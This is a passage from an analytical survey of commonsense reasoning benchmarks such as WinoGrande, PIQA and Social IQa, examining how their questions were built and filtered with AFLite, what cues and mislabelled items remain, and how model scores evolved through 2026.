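In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could still answer the validation questions after the questions were reworded. They had five large language models rewrite each sentence so that the blank came at the end, then picked the best version of each by hand and corrected 433 of those. They dropped 82 questions (6.5% of the validation set) as faulty, for instance because of bad grammar or because word association gave the answer away. That share is close to the 6% of test questions that people get wrong.

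| Model | Original | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, 66 billion parameters | 69% | 58% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 69% | 58% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 78% | 70% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 74% | 68% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 66% | 56% |

All ten models in the main comparison lost 6 to 12 points. Gevers and colleagues concluded that models rely on artifacts or memorisation, and that AFLite may no longer work against large language models.

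They found little sign of memorisation. The Pythia models were trained on a public collection of text that contains none of the validation questions, yet the largest model's score fell from 63% to 52%. The training data of the first Llama models contained 22 of the questions, mostly quoted in academic papers, and the models did not do significantly better on those.

The case for artifacts is weaker than it looks, because the scoring changed along with the wording. For the original sentences, Gevers and colleagues filled the blank with each option o and added up the log-probabilities of the words after it. In the reworded sentences nothing follows the blank, so they scored the option itself:

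original: S(o) = Σₜ log P(wₜ | earlier words, including o), over the words after the blank

reworded: S(o) = log P(o | the rest of the sentence)

The second score depends on how common the option is. A model may give "roses" a higher probability than "carnations" in almost any sentence because the word is more frequent. The first score largely avoids this because it compares the same later words under both options. Gevers and colleagues regard the second score as the better test of whether a model knows what the blank refers to, but they can't attribute the whole drop to the wording. Scoring both versions of the sentences the same way, for example by having models choose between listed options, would show how much of the drop the wording explains.

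The larger Gemma model's low score is another reason to be cautious about measured scores, because its developers had reported 83.7% on WinoGrande, 18 points more than Gevers and colleagues measured.

A follow-up study, *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026), examined whether the reworded test, WinoWhat, is a better guide to what models can do. It tested 23 open models on four commonsense benchmarks, a revised version of each, and eight other tasks that require similar reasoning, such as tracking a character's false beliefs. WinoWhat was the only revision that clearly changed the models' ranking. None of the revisions predicted performance on the other tasks better than the originals did, though some of those tasks had fewer than a hundred questions, so small improvements would have been hard to detect.

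### Faulty questions and later scores

Some poor questions got through both the human checks and the filter. Kocijan and colleagues point to one in which a doctor diagnoses Justin with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, and the solver has to say who had terrible nerves. Anyone can answer it by linking "nerves" with "anxiety". In another, a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths because the ___ were square, so the sentence contains its own answer. Like any filter that keeps what a model gets wrong, AFLite also tends to keep mislabelled questions.

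*Dataset Cartography* reports that two of its authors relabelled a sample of training questions. Of the questions that an automatic check had passed as clean, they judged about 13% to be mislabelled or ambiguous. In one training question, Jason got into deep financial trouble, unlike Joel, because ___ managed his money badly. The official answer is Joel, but it should be Jason.

Sakaguchi and colleagues had extrapolated RoBERTa's learning curve and estimated that models would need more than 118,000 training questions to match people. As with HellaSwag's forecast of a billion GPU-hours, better models made the estimate obsolete. By early 2021 UNICORN, a model trained on several commonsense datasets, led the WinoGrande leaderboard with 91.2%. In 2022, *ST-MoE* reported 96.1% for a fine-tuned model with 269 billion parameters.

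| Date | Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 79.1% |
| 2021 | UNICORN, fine-tuned | 91.2% |
| 2022 | ST-MoE-32B, fine-tuned | 96.1% |
| 2023 | GPT-4, a few examples | 87.5% |
| September 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B, no examples | 76.3% |
| September 2026 | Jev, no examples | 91.4% |
| – | People | 94.0% |

The rows mix validation and test questions. The 2026 scores come from *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026). Jev is a commercial model that picks from fixed options and does not generate text. Among the tests scored by accuracy, its lead over Qwen was largest on WinoGrande. Qwen is a recent open model that also had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Jev's training data are not public, so it may have seen the validation questions. Small open models that have only been pretrained do worse still, scoring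 between 61% and 71% in *Think Twice*.

Qwen3.8-27B has about 80 times as many parameters as RoBERTa and seven more years of research behind it, yet it scores three points lower. The main difference is that RoBERTa trained on 40,938 WinoGrande questions. RoBERTa may have learned from them how WinoGrande's writers use contrasts like the one between William and Jason, or patterns that AFLite missed. Testing RoBERTa and Qwen on new twins by other writers would show how much of RoBERTa's advantage is specific to this dataset.

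## PIQA and filtering questions about the physical world

AFLite needs only labelled questions, so it can also filter a test whose answers are whole instructions. One such test is PIQA (Physical Interaction: Question Answering), which gives a practical goal and two ways to achieve it. The test-taker picks the better one, and guessing scores 50%. In one question, the goal is to make an outdoor pillow, and the solutions are:

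- "Blow into a tin can and tie with rubber band"
- "Blow into a trash bag and tie with rubber band"

The second is right because a bag inflates and a can doesn't.

Bisk, Zellers and colleagues (2020) chose physical questions for *PIQA* because they expected models that learn only from text to have trouble with facts about objects that everyone knows but seldom writes down, such as that a toothpick is a bad tool for applying eyeshadow.

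### How workers wrote the questions

At first, the researchers asked crowd workers to name a task and a tool for it. People mostly thought of the kitchen and the garage, so forks, knives, hammers and drills dominated the data. To prompt less obvious ideas, the researchers gave each worker an article from Instructables, a website where people explain how to build, cook and repair things. The worker used the article to think of two goals, and for each wrote a solution and then a "trick", a similar solution that would fail. The researchers asked for subtle tricks and ruled out obvious ones, such as cooking with motor oil.

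Other workers checked the questions, using a button that highlighted where the two solutions differed. Bisk and colleagues removed questions on which the checkers disagreed, including valid ones that needed expert knowledge of subjects such as woodworking. The training set has 16,113 questions, according to the dataset's Hugging Face page, *Physical Interaction*. The validation set has about 2,000 and the test set about 3,000.

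In about 60% of the questions, the solutions differ by only a word or two. In some of the others, both solutions might work, but one is more sensible. For example, to keep the clocks in a house accurate, one person could shout the time from a solar clock while another checks each clock indoors, or the owner could buy digital clocks.

### Cues in the changed word

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes PIQA as resistant to surface heuristics because its options are so close in plausibility. The way fine-tuned models choose between the options gives this some support. As on COPA, the model converts each solution's embedding z to a score, y = w·z + b. The probability it gives the first solution is then

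P(s₁) = e^(y₁) / (e^(y₁) + e^(y₂)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·(z₁ − z₂)))

Only the difference between the two solutions' embeddings matters. When the solutions share their length, topic and style, those features add about equally to both scores and cancel out. Right and wrong solutions in PIQA both average 21.3 words, so PIQA lacks the small difference in average length that helped a classifier on Story Cloze.

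The changed word can still be a cue. Workers wrote the right solution first and then altered it, sometimes by adding a negation or changing a number. If such words appear mostly in wrong solutions, a model can learn to avoid them. A change can also make a solution bad for almost any goal, like the half-inch-thick needle in a question about piercing ears. A question about reducing wear on a non-stick muffin pan is better, because bakers use both of the options it offers, paper liners or grease and flour, so the answer depends on the goal.

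Bisk and colleagues compared the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in right and wrong solutions and found an overlap of at least 85% for each part of speech. This is weak evidence against word cues, because a word can appear in both sets and still predict the answer. For example, a word that appears in 90 wrong solutions and 10 right ones predicts the answer nine times out of ten. Niven and Kao's productivity measure would detect such a word.

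### What AFLite did

Bisk and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-Large on 5,000 questions and used it to compute embeddings for the rest. AFLite used these embeddings to select which questions to delete, as it had for WinoGrande.

The PIQA paper refers readers to the WinoGrande paper for details. It doesn't report how many questions AFLite started with or removed, what threshold it used, or how the embeddings of two solutions were fed into one classifier. About 21,000 questions remain. If the researchers discarded the 5,000 questions used for fine-tuning, as Sakaguchi and colleagues did with theirs, they must have started with about 26,000 plus the number AFLite removed.

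It is also unclear whether PIQA's training set contains only questions that survived filtering. Bisk and colleagues write that AFLite automatically produced all three sets, which suggests that it does. But WinoGrande's sets came from AFLite too, and most of its usual training set consists of questions AFLite had removed. RoBERTa learned PIQA well but stayed at chance after training on WinoGrande's 9,248 surviving questions. This may be because PIQA's training set includes deleted questions, because AFLite filtered it less severely, or because 16,000 questions are enough for the model to start learning.

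Bisk and colleagues also did not publish any scores from before the filtering or from the solutions alone. They measured length and vocabulary on the finished training set, so the close match could come from the workers' small edits, from AFLite or from both. To distinguish the effects of the edits and AFLite, one could train a model on the solutions alone, before and after filtering, and score the pairs that differ by a single word separately from the rest.

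### The filter model came last

| Model | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 70.9% | 69.2% |
| BERT-Large | 67.1% | 66.8% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 79.2% | 77.1% |
| People (majority vote) | 94.9% | – |

The filter model got the best score on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, but on PIQA, BERT did worse than GPT, which is older, has about a third as many parameters, and scores lower than BERT on most other tests. Bisk and colleagues attribute this to the filtering. Their explanation is consistent with the trial on aNLI, in which each model scored lower on the version it had filtered. BERT's fine-tuning was also unstable, with some runs ending near chance, although the researchers tried many settings and kept the best run. Without a score from before the filtering, we can't tell how many points BERT lost because of AFLite.

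RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT, scored 10 points higher. Either the penalty from filtering hardly carried over to such a similar model, or RoBERTa's better pretraining outweighed it.

The human score is for the validation set and comes from workers who had scored at least 90% on a qualifying test. RoBERTa scored 15.7 points lower on the same set. Bisk and colleagues report a gap of roughly 18 points, but they compare the human validation score with RoBERTa's test score.

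### The words RoBERTa got wrong

Bisk and colleagues also examined pairs of solutions that differ by a single word. RoBERTa chose correctly 90% of the time when the word was "spoon", 75% for "water" and 66% for "freeze". For "before", "after", "top" and "bottom", its accuracy was close to chance. It missed a question about removing a strawberry's stem with a straw, which requires knowing whether to push from the top or the bottom.

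The researchers suggest that questions with "spoon" as the changed word are easy because a fork, knife or toothpick can seldom replace a spoon. Water has many more uses, and workers swapped it for milk, alcohol and other things. There are too few questions to support much of this. "Water" is the changed word in about 300 training questions, which implies fewer than 40 in the validation set. With so few, RoBERTa's 75% accuracy on the "water" questions is indistinguishable from its average of 79%.

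The failures on "before" and "top" are more convincing because they recur across several words of the same kind. A general preference for "top" over "bottom" would help little, since the right choice depends on the goal, but a preference for "spoon" might help a lot. Bisk and colleagues don't report how often "spoon" appeared in the right solution, so the 90% accuracy on "spoon" could reflect either knowledge of spoons or use of the word as a cue.

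RoBERTa's accuracy fell somewhat as the two solutions became more different. If it had relied mainly on style, its accuracy would probably have risen, because longer differences leave more room for stylistic cues. But AFLite may have removed the questions where such cues worked, and long pairs like the one about clocks may also be harder to judge.

### Scores up to 2026

The later scores in the table come from LLM Reference's *PIQA* page, except for the range from *Think Twice*.

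| Date | Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | RoBERTa-Large, fine-tuned | 77.1% |
| 2021 | Gopher, 280 billion parameters, no examples | 81.8% |
| 2022 | Chinchilla, 70 billion, no examples | 81.8% |
| 2023 | Llama 2, 34 billion, no examples | 81.9% |
| 2024 | Phi-3.5-MoE, five examples | 88.6% |
| 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, no examples | 84.7% |
| October 2026 | Small open models in *Think Twice* | 76–82% |
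| November 2026 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, five examples | 96.0% |
| – | People | 94.9% |

For years, models tested without examples scored close to 82% on PIQA, and size made little difference. Apple's OpenELM-3B, with 3 billion parameters, scored 78.2%, less than four points below a model nearly a hundred times as large. Baidu's ERNIE then passed the human score, and the three other models in Baidu's comparison scored between 93.6% and 95.2%.

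Part of that jump probably comes from the scoring. Baidu counts exact matches, which normally means the model is given both solutions and outputs its choice. The usual method compares the probabilities of the two solutions, which can favour whichever of two swapped words is more common. ERNIE was also given five solved examples, and it may have memorised the validation answers, which have been public for years.

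Bisk and colleagues had predicted that models trained on web text might overtake people. When they read through RoBERTa's errors, they found that some of the answers marked wrong were right, though they needed a web search to confirm this, and they didn't report how many. The human majority disagreed with the answer key on 5.1% of the questions, roughly 100 in the validation set, but that figure includes both wrong labels and human error. An audit by a language model would give only a rough estimate. For example, when Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash label HellaSwag's questions in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, it found more than one correct option in 8.0% of them, less than half the share that Claude had found.

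Gevers and Daelemans tested models on a paraphrased version of PIQA with about 1,800 questions, and the models ranked in much the same order as on the original. The models could still be relying on cues, because all of them could lose points without changing rank, and paraphrasing an absurd solution doesn't make it less absurd.

Their results also cast some doubt on whether PIQA measures physical common sense in particular. If it did, PIQA scores should predict performance on other physical tasks better than scores on a test of social situations do. The commonsense tests helped predict scores on TRIP, which involves tracking the physical state of objects through a story, but across the whole set there was little sign that each test best predicted performance in its own subject.

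### Global PIQA

*Global PIQA* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2025) extended the format to 141 language varieties with the help of more than 350 researchers. Most wrote their questions by hand in a language they speak. The main set has 100 questions in each of 136 varieties, and about 60% of them involve local foods, customs or other cultural details. A second set has 103 questions with four options each, meant to avoid such details. Native speakers checked the translations of this set into 131 varieties.

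They asked contributors to make the two solutions as similar as possible, then read English translations and dropped trivial questions, such as whether heated water becomes hot or cold. They did not use a model-based filter, and the only cue they filtered for automatically was length. Where a language had surplus questions, they removed those whose solutions differed in length by more than about 25 characters, about 1,600 questions in total. Longer text tends to get a lower total probability, which would push pretrained models towards the shorter solution.

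AFLite would have been impractical for Global PIQA, because many of the languages had little more than 100 questions, and each AFLite classifier for WinoGrande trained on 10,000. Selecting questions that a model got wrong would also have mixed failures of common sense with errors caused by poor language comprehension.

One group of Estonian contributors filtered their questions by trying them on six language models and dropping or editing those that all six answered correctly. This is a mild filter, because a question stays if even one model gets it wrong. The best model scores 99% on the final Estonian set, which may include questions from a second group.

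Work on the translated set also included looking for ideas among questions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.5 had got wrong. The search was limited to questions with an unambiguously correct answer, to avoid collecting mislabeled questions along with hard ones.

That precaution was sensible, because early checks had found many reversed labels in two contributed datasets. In a later review, native speakers changed 7.3% of the main set's questions. Chang and colleagues also used low model scores as a reason to check the data. When GPT-5 scored below 90% in Mandarin, a native speaker answered the questions and got 95% right in simplified characters and 93% in traditional. The team then revised questions where the speaker's answer differed from the key.

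Some of the closed models tested in 2026 average more than 90% on both sets. The best of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered every question in the translated set correctly in English but only 32% in Ekpeye, a Nigerian language. Guessing would score 25%. The questions are the same in both languages, except for two that Ekpeye has no words for, so nearly all of the difficulty comes from the language.

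## Social IQa and wrong answers borrowed from other questions

Many of the candidate wrong answers in Social IQa, a test of common sense about people, were first written as right answers to a different question. The workers who wrote them therefore didn't have to make up anything false, whereas PIQA's workers had to invent solutions that would fail.

Each question in *Social IQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) gives a short social situation, asks about the motives, feelings or next steps of someone in it, and offers three answers, so guessing scores 33.3%. In one, Tracy accidentally presses upon Austin in a small elevator, and it is awkward. The question is why Tracy did this, and the answers are "get very close to Austin", "squeeze into the elevator" and "get flirty with Austin". The second is right, because there was no room.

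### From an event to a question

The situations come from *ATOMIC* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2018), a knowledge base of 877,000 short descriptions of everyday causes and effects, such as "if X pays Y a compliment, then Y will likely return it". The descriptions cover 24,000 events and nine types of inference. Six types concern the main person, such as what they intended or needed beforehand, and three concern the other people involved (*Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, 2022).

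Crowd workers turned the events into questions in several steps:

1. A worker makes an event such as "PersonX spills ___ all over the floor" into a sentence about Alex and some food.
2. A worker expands the sentence into a fuller situation, edits an automatically generated question about it, and writes two right answers and two wrong ones. The wrong ones should match the right ones in topic, length and style.
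3. In a separate task, workers see the same situation with a different question and write two right answers to that. These become wrong answers to the original question, and Sap and colleagues call them question-switching answers.
4. The researchers pick one of the right answers at random, and the two of the four wrong answers that it least implies.
5. Three workers vote on each question. Five more vote on the development and test questions, and any question without a majority goes.

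The resulting dataset has 33,410 questions for training, 1,954 for development and 2,224 for testing. All questions based on the same ATOMIC event are in the same set.

### Right answers to the wrong question

The example in the paper is Alex's spilled food, with the question of what Alex will want to do next.

| Answer | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| mop up | right answer |
| have slippery hands | right answer to "What did Alex need to do before this?" |
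| get ready to eat | right answer to the same switched question |
| taste the food | apparently handwritten as a wrong answer |
| run around in the mess | apparently handwritten as a wrong answer |

Tasting food off the floor is odd whatever the question is, but getting ready to eat fits the story and is wrong only because of the word "next" in the question. The replacement question is always of a similar type, so questions about wants, needs and motives can replace each other, as can those about feelings and character.

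To measure the benefit, Sap and colleagues looked up the words of each answer in a lexicon that rates how pleasant, how intense and how much in control a word sounds. They compared the averages using Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation:

d = (mean of A − mean of B) / s

| A compared with B | Pleasantness | Intensity | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten wrong answers, right answers | −0.42 | −0.07 | −0.34 |
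| Handwritten wrong answers, switched answers | −0.34 | −0.02 | −0.26 |
| Right answers, switched answers | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

People asked to write a wrong answer tend to write something unpleasant, as they did for Story Cloze. If pleasantness scores follow a bell curve, someone who chose the more pleasant of a random right answer and a random handwritten wrong one would be correct about 62% of the time. With a wrong answer borrowed from another question, the same method would be correct about 53% of the time, so borrowing answers nearly removes this cue.

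Borrowing wrong answers from other questions can also introduce a new cue, because a borrowed answer may keep the grammar of its original question. In one example, Kai orders something from Amazon on Will's computer, and the question is what Kai will want to do next. One option, "wanted to save money on shipping", reads like an answer to why Kai did it, so a model could reject it on the tense alone.

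BERT-Large's scores on the development set give some idea of how much the answers reveal:

| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Situation, question and answers | 66.0% |
| Question and answers | 52.7% |
| Situation and answers | 52.1% |
| Answers only | 45.5% |

Given only the answers, BERT kept over a third of its margin over guessing, so some cues remain. The 52.1% it scored without the question is less worrying. If a question has one handwritten and one switched wrong answer, a reader who rejected the handwritten one as absurd and guessed between the other two would score 50% without using any spurious cue.

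Sap and colleagues don't report how many wrong answers of each kind ended up in the final questions, or how well a model does on each kind when it sees only the answers. Testing such a model separately on questions with only handwritten wrong answers and on questions with only switched ones would have measured the benefit of switched answers much more directly than word ratings do.

Some of BERT's published mistakes are at least the kind that switching should cause. In one question, Alex beats Aubrey, who is older and stronger, at arm wrestling, and the test-taker must say how Alex feels. The right answer is "boastful". BERT chose one of the two wrong answers, "ashamed" and "they need to practice more", both of which suit Aubrey.

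### Was it filtered with AFLite?

The Social IQa paper never names AFLite, though the dataset is sometimes described as having been filtered with it. The paper describes its filter in one sentence, which says that a "deep stylistic classifier" removed easier questions from the development and test sets, and it gives no threshold or count of the questions removed. In the final version, that sentence cites the WinoGrande paper, which is probably how the description arose. Bisk and colleagues, by contrast, name the algorithm and identify the model that supplied PIQA's embeddings.

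The classifier may still have been some version of AFLite, since Ronan Le Bras and Yejin Choi worked on both Social IQa and WinoGrande. But Le Bras and colleagues did not list Social IQa when they reviewed the datasets built by adversarial filtering. They named HellaSwag and aNLI, and traced AFLite to WinoGrande. We can say only that Social IQa applied a light, model-based style filter to its evaluation questions and no others. The paper's use of "adversarial" is also confusing, because it describes question switching, which doesn't involve a model.

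Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) made the opposite mistake in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They chose Social IQa for their experiments partly because they believed that nobody had yet applied a model-adversarial procedure to it, but they used its development set, which is one of the two splits that the classifier had filtered.

Sap and colleagues also tried removing easy questions from the training set, but this did not significantly change performance. RoBERTa scored at chance after training on WinoGrande's filtered set, which suggests that Sap and colleagues used a much gentler filter, though WinoGrande's filtered set was also far smaller.

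The effect of filtering on the scores is harder to establish. The conclusion of one version of the paper still has figures that seem to come from an earlier dataset, with 45,000 questions and scores of 77% for the best model and 90% for people. The results table in the same version gives 66.0% for BERT-Large and 88.1% for people on the development set. If filtering caused the whole change, it lowered BERT's score by 11 points and people's by only two, which would be a very good result for a filter. But the question set may also have changed in other ways, and the paper has no direct comparison.

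### Preventing cues or deleting them

Question switching has a clear advantage over AFLite because it uses no filter model, whose particular weaknesses would determine which questions stay. It also protects the training and test sets equally. And because each switched answer was written as a correct answer to another question, it avoids the traces that aNLI's workers could leave when they edited a good explanation into a bad one.

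However, the method is narrower because it needs several distinct questions about one situation, which ATOMIC's nine types happened to supply. There is no obvious way to apply it to a Winograd sentence with two names. Like the other top-down repairs, it also works only against cues that a researcher already knows about, in this case the ones people introduce when they write wrong answers.

Phang and colleagues later ran AFLite, which deletes questions that weak classifiers find easy, on four datasets, including Social IQa, with 18 different filter models. In most cases the first round removed more than half of the evaluation questions. Most models still scored far above chance on the remaining Social IQa questions, even after filtering with the strongest models, while on SNLI and MultiNLI the strongest filters pushed every model close to chance. Phang and colleagues guess that Social IQa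 was harder for the models to begin with, so the weak classifiers found fewer easy questions to remove. Better-made wrong answers would have the same effect, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

### Scores since 2019

BERT-Large scored 64.5% on the test set. Human accuracy, measured by having three new workers answer 400 test questions, was 86.0% in an earlier version of the paper and 84.4% in the final one. The difference is within the margin of error for a sample of that size.

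Sap and colleagues estimated from BERT's learning curve that it would need nearly a million training questions to pass 80%. Like the forecasts for HellaSwag and WinoGrande, this estimate held only for the model it was based on. DeBERTa passed 80% with the original 33,000 questions. The table's 2021 scores come from Phang and colleagues and from *UNICORN on RAINBOW* (Lourie, Le Bras and colleagues, 2021), and the 2024 scores come from an audit described below.

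| Date | Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | GPT, fine-tuned | 63.0% |
| 2019 | BERT-Large, fine-tuned | 64.5% |
| 2021 | RoBERTa-Large, fine-tuned | 77.4% |
| 2021 | DeBERTa-Large (improved pretraining), fine-tuned | 81.2% |
| 2021 | UNICORN, fine-tuned | 83.2% |
| 2024 | GPT-4, ten examples | 81.7% |
| 2024 | Yi 34B, ten examples | 87.0% |
| – | People | 84.4% or 86.0% |

The rows mix development and test questions, and the 2024 scores rest on about 115 questions each.

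Training on ATOMIC might help a model for reasons that have little to do with social sense. Lourie and colleagues trained a model on ATOMIC alongside each of six commonsense tests and concluded that only Social IQa benefited, perhaps because its questions came from ATOMIC. But in their results with the full training data, scores rose by 1.2 points both on Social IQa (from 73.8% to 75.0%) and on WinoGrande, which has no connection to ATOMIC.

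Training on Social IQa first also raised BERT's best score by about three points on COPA and about six on the original Winograd questions. As with aNLI, the training set was unfiltered, so the gain is not evidence that filtering helps.

### Rating each answer on its own

In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024) checked the answer key for 125 randomly chosen development questions. They showed people one answer at a time and asked them to rate it from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Each answer got five ratings, and nobody rated two answers to the same question. If the key is right, the official answer should have the highest average rating.

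In 28 of the 125 questions (22.4%), the official answer did not have the highest average rating. In one, Ash redeems themselves by retaking a test they had failed, and the question is how Ash will feel. "Proud" averaged 4.8, "relieved" 4.2 and "accomplished" 3.6, but "proud" is not the official answer. All three are reasonable, and "relieved" would have averaged 4.75 if the one rater who gave it a 2 were excluded.

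Palta and colleagues then read all 28 questions and found that most were faulty. The most common faults were ambiguity and answers that don't fit the question. They also checked 28 questions chosen at random from the rest and found nothing wrong with most of them. In one ambiguous question, Robin changes Aubrey into clean clothes, and the task is to choose a description of Robin. Both "a kind caretaker" and "a reliable friend" could be right, depending on how the two know each other.

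In another, Skylar goes back to check the stove, and the question is what Skylar needed to do before this. The options are "anxious", "good" and "needed to have turned on the toaster". The first two look like answers to a question about feelings. They resemble an error in question switching, but the published rules never swap those two types of question, so a worker may have misread the task.

Switching is a more likely cause of cases like Ash's. It can swap answers between a question about how someone feels and one about what the person is like, and a word such as "proud" answers both. The final vote should catch such overlaps but evidently missed some. This explanation would be easy to check if the dataset recorded which wrong answers were switched.

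The 22.4% is not the share of wrong answers in the key, because five ratings per answer leave a lot of noise. When Palta and colleagues showed new people all three options together, the majority chose the official answer in over 87% of the questions. People agreed with the key 71.2% of the time on the problematic questions and 94.4% on the others. Nine language models averaged 53.8% on the problematic questions and 84.1% on the others. Seeing the options side by side probably helps people work out what the question writer meant, a test-taking skill that may not be part of understanding people.

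### A test that people find hard

People score in the mid-eighties on Social IQa, compared with 94% or more on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and PIQA, although Sap and colleagues wanted questions that were easy for humans. The answer key was decided by majority vote, so the human score measures how often one small group of people agrees with another. Suppose 60% of people favour one answer to a question and 40% favour another. A vote of five people would put the less popular answer in the key about 32% of the time. Even when the key has the popular answer, a majority of three new voters would agree with it only about 65% of the time.

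Some of this disagreement comes from the subject matter. Palta and colleagues ran the same audit on CommonsenseQA, a test of general knowledge about the world, and raters agreed more on its answers. Social IQa's least plausible answers also averaged 2.12 on the five-point scale, compared with 1.43 for CommonsenseQA's. Test builders want wrong answers to be nearly plausible, as long as they aren't also right. The style filter may have made the problem worse by keeping ambiguous questions.

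Model scores above about 85% are hard to interpret. A fine-tuned model is trained on 33,000 official answers and can learn how Social IQa's workers usually settled doubtful cases, while the people who set the human score had no such training. Small gaps between models are also hard to interpret. In Palta and colleagues' tests, GPT-4's plausibility ratings matched people's more closely than any other model's did, but it scored five points below Yi 34B against the answer key. That gap is only six questions, fewer than the number of problematic ones in the sample.

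Newer social tests try to handle graded answers in other ways. *NICE* (2026) has models rank three options from best to worst, and takes its human baseline from 14 adults who did the same. *ZenGen* (2026) introduces SoMBench, which has several kinds of question about each of 284 scenarios. Models filter for harder variants, and experts then check that each remaining question has a definite answer. The best of 20 models scored 72.08% on SoMBench.

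## Testing AFLite on SNLI, ImageNet and synthetic data

In 2020, Le Bras and colleagues ran AFLite on existing datasets and compared models' accuracy before and after filtering, a comparison that neither the WinoGrande paper nor the PIQA paper makes. They planted artificial cues in synthetic data to see whether the algorithm would remove them, then filtered three language datasets and the image dataset ImageNet. They also trained models on the filtered data and tested them on questions from other sources.

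### What AFLite tries to minimise

The 2020 paper also supplies a theory of the algorithm. Let S be a set of questions with fixed embeddings. Set aside a random part T, train a linear classifier on the rest, and measure the share of T that it answers correctly. The average of that share over all choices of T is the *representation bias* of S:

R(S) = E_T [ (1/|T|) Σ c(i, T) ], summed over the questions i in T

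Here c(i, T) is 1 if the classifier trained without T answers question i correctly, and 0 otherwise. A high R means the embeddings contain patterns that carry over from one part of the set to another. The ideal filter, AFOpt, would pick the subset of at least n questions with the lowest R. This criterion is close to Zellers and colleagues' definition of an adversarial dataset. If T is always a single question and the loss just counts errors, their leave-one-out error equals 1 − R.

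R describes a whole set, but a filter has to decide about individual questions, so Le Bras and colleagues rearrange the sum. If all parts T of a given size are equally likely, each question falls into T with probability |T|/|S|, which gives

R(S) = Σ (|T|/|S|) · (1/|T|) · s(i) = (1/|S|) Σ s(i), summed over the questions i in S

where s(i) is the chance that a classifier answers question i correctly when i is in the held-out part. That is AFLite's predictability score, so the representation bias is the average score. If four questions score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, R is 0.7.

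Each deletion changes the training data for all the other questions, so deleting the highest-scoring questions doesn't guarantee the exact optimum, as it would if the scores were fixed. Suppose a word points to the right answer in 60 questions and to the wrong one in 40. Deleting 20 of the 60 makes the word useless as a cue, but deleting all 60 makes it a reliable sign of the wrong answer. Finding the optimum would mean comparing every possible subset, and there are about 10²⁹ ways to choose 50 questions from 100.

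AFLite approximates this optimum greedily, deleting a slice of the highest-scoring examples in each round without looking ahead. On SNLI, each slice was at most 10,000 examples, about 2% of the starting set. With smaller slices, the deletions would follow the changing scores more closely, but filtering would take longer.

One problem with the theory is that R can fall below chance. Suppose 100 questions are split evenly between the answers A and B, and a classifier always gives the most common answer in its training data. If it is tested on each question after training on the other 99, it is always wrong, because leaving out an A gives B the majority and vice versa. R is then zero. A filter that fully minimised R would therefore go beyond removing useful patterns and produce a dataset whose patterns mislead classifiers. AFLite's rule against deleting questions that score below 0.75 limits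 this but, judging by WinoGrande's last rounds, may not prevent it.

### Circles with planted cues

The synthetic trial is the only one with a known right answer, because nobody has a full list of the spurious cues in a real dataset. Its data are points in two concentric circular regions, and the task is to classify each point by region. No straight line separates the regions, so a linear model fails, but a support vector machine with a non-linear kernel can learn the boundary.

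Le Bras and colleagues then gave each point extra coordinates. For 75% of the points in each class, these came from a distribution specific to the class, and for the rest they were noise. A linear model that classified all the points with this cue correctly and the rest at chance would score 87.5%. The table gives accuracy before and after AFLite at four degrees of separation between the regions.

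| Separation | Linear, before | Linear, after | Non-linear, before | Non-linear, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 83.5% | 50.7% | 97.0% | 90.7% |
| 0.7 | 74.3% | 52.4% | 89.9% | 82.5% |
| 0.6 | 74.3% | 53.1% | 87.6% | 77.8% |
| 0.4 | 75.4% | 53.4% | 83.8% | 70.7% |

The linear model falls almost to chance each time, so AFLite removed the planted cue. The non-linear model keeps most of its accuracy, as it should if the filter left the real task intact. It still loses between 6 and 13 points, and the loss grows as the regions get closer together. Some of this loss is expected, because the non-linear model had also used the cue. The paper mentions a baseline without planted cues but gives no figures for it, so we can't tell whether AFLite also removed points that were merely easy.

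The trial also favors AFLite because a linear classifier can use the planted cue, which is the kind AFLite targets, but can't do the real task at all. With a fine-tuned model's embeddings, a linear classifier can often do the real task too, so cues are much harder to separate from ability.

In the dataset with the widest separation, the researchers also flipped the labels of some points that carried the cue, and AFLite removed most of them. These points were presumably predictable because the cue agreed with the flipped label. An ordinary mislabelled question usually has no such cue, so the result doesn't show that AFLite removes labelling errors in general.

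### SNLI before and after

For SNLI, Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on a random tenth of the sentence pairs and used it to compute embeddings for the rest. They repeated the filtering with embeddings from BERT and from an ESIM network that used GloVe, an older set of fixed word embeddings. Each filtered column gives results for models trained and tested on that version of SNLI.

| | All of SNLI | Random subset | ESIM filter | BERT filter | RoBERTa filter |
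|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 550,000 | 92,000 | 138,000 | 109,000 | 92,000 |
| ESIM+ELMo | 88.7% | 86.0% | 61.5% | 54.2% | 51.9% |
| BERT | 91.3% | 87.6% | 74.7% | 61.8% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 78.9% | 71.4% | 62.6% |
| Word associations only | 54.5% | 52.0% | 41.1% | 41.5% | 41.9% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 53.6% | 49.5% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 82.3% | 80.3% | 77.8% |

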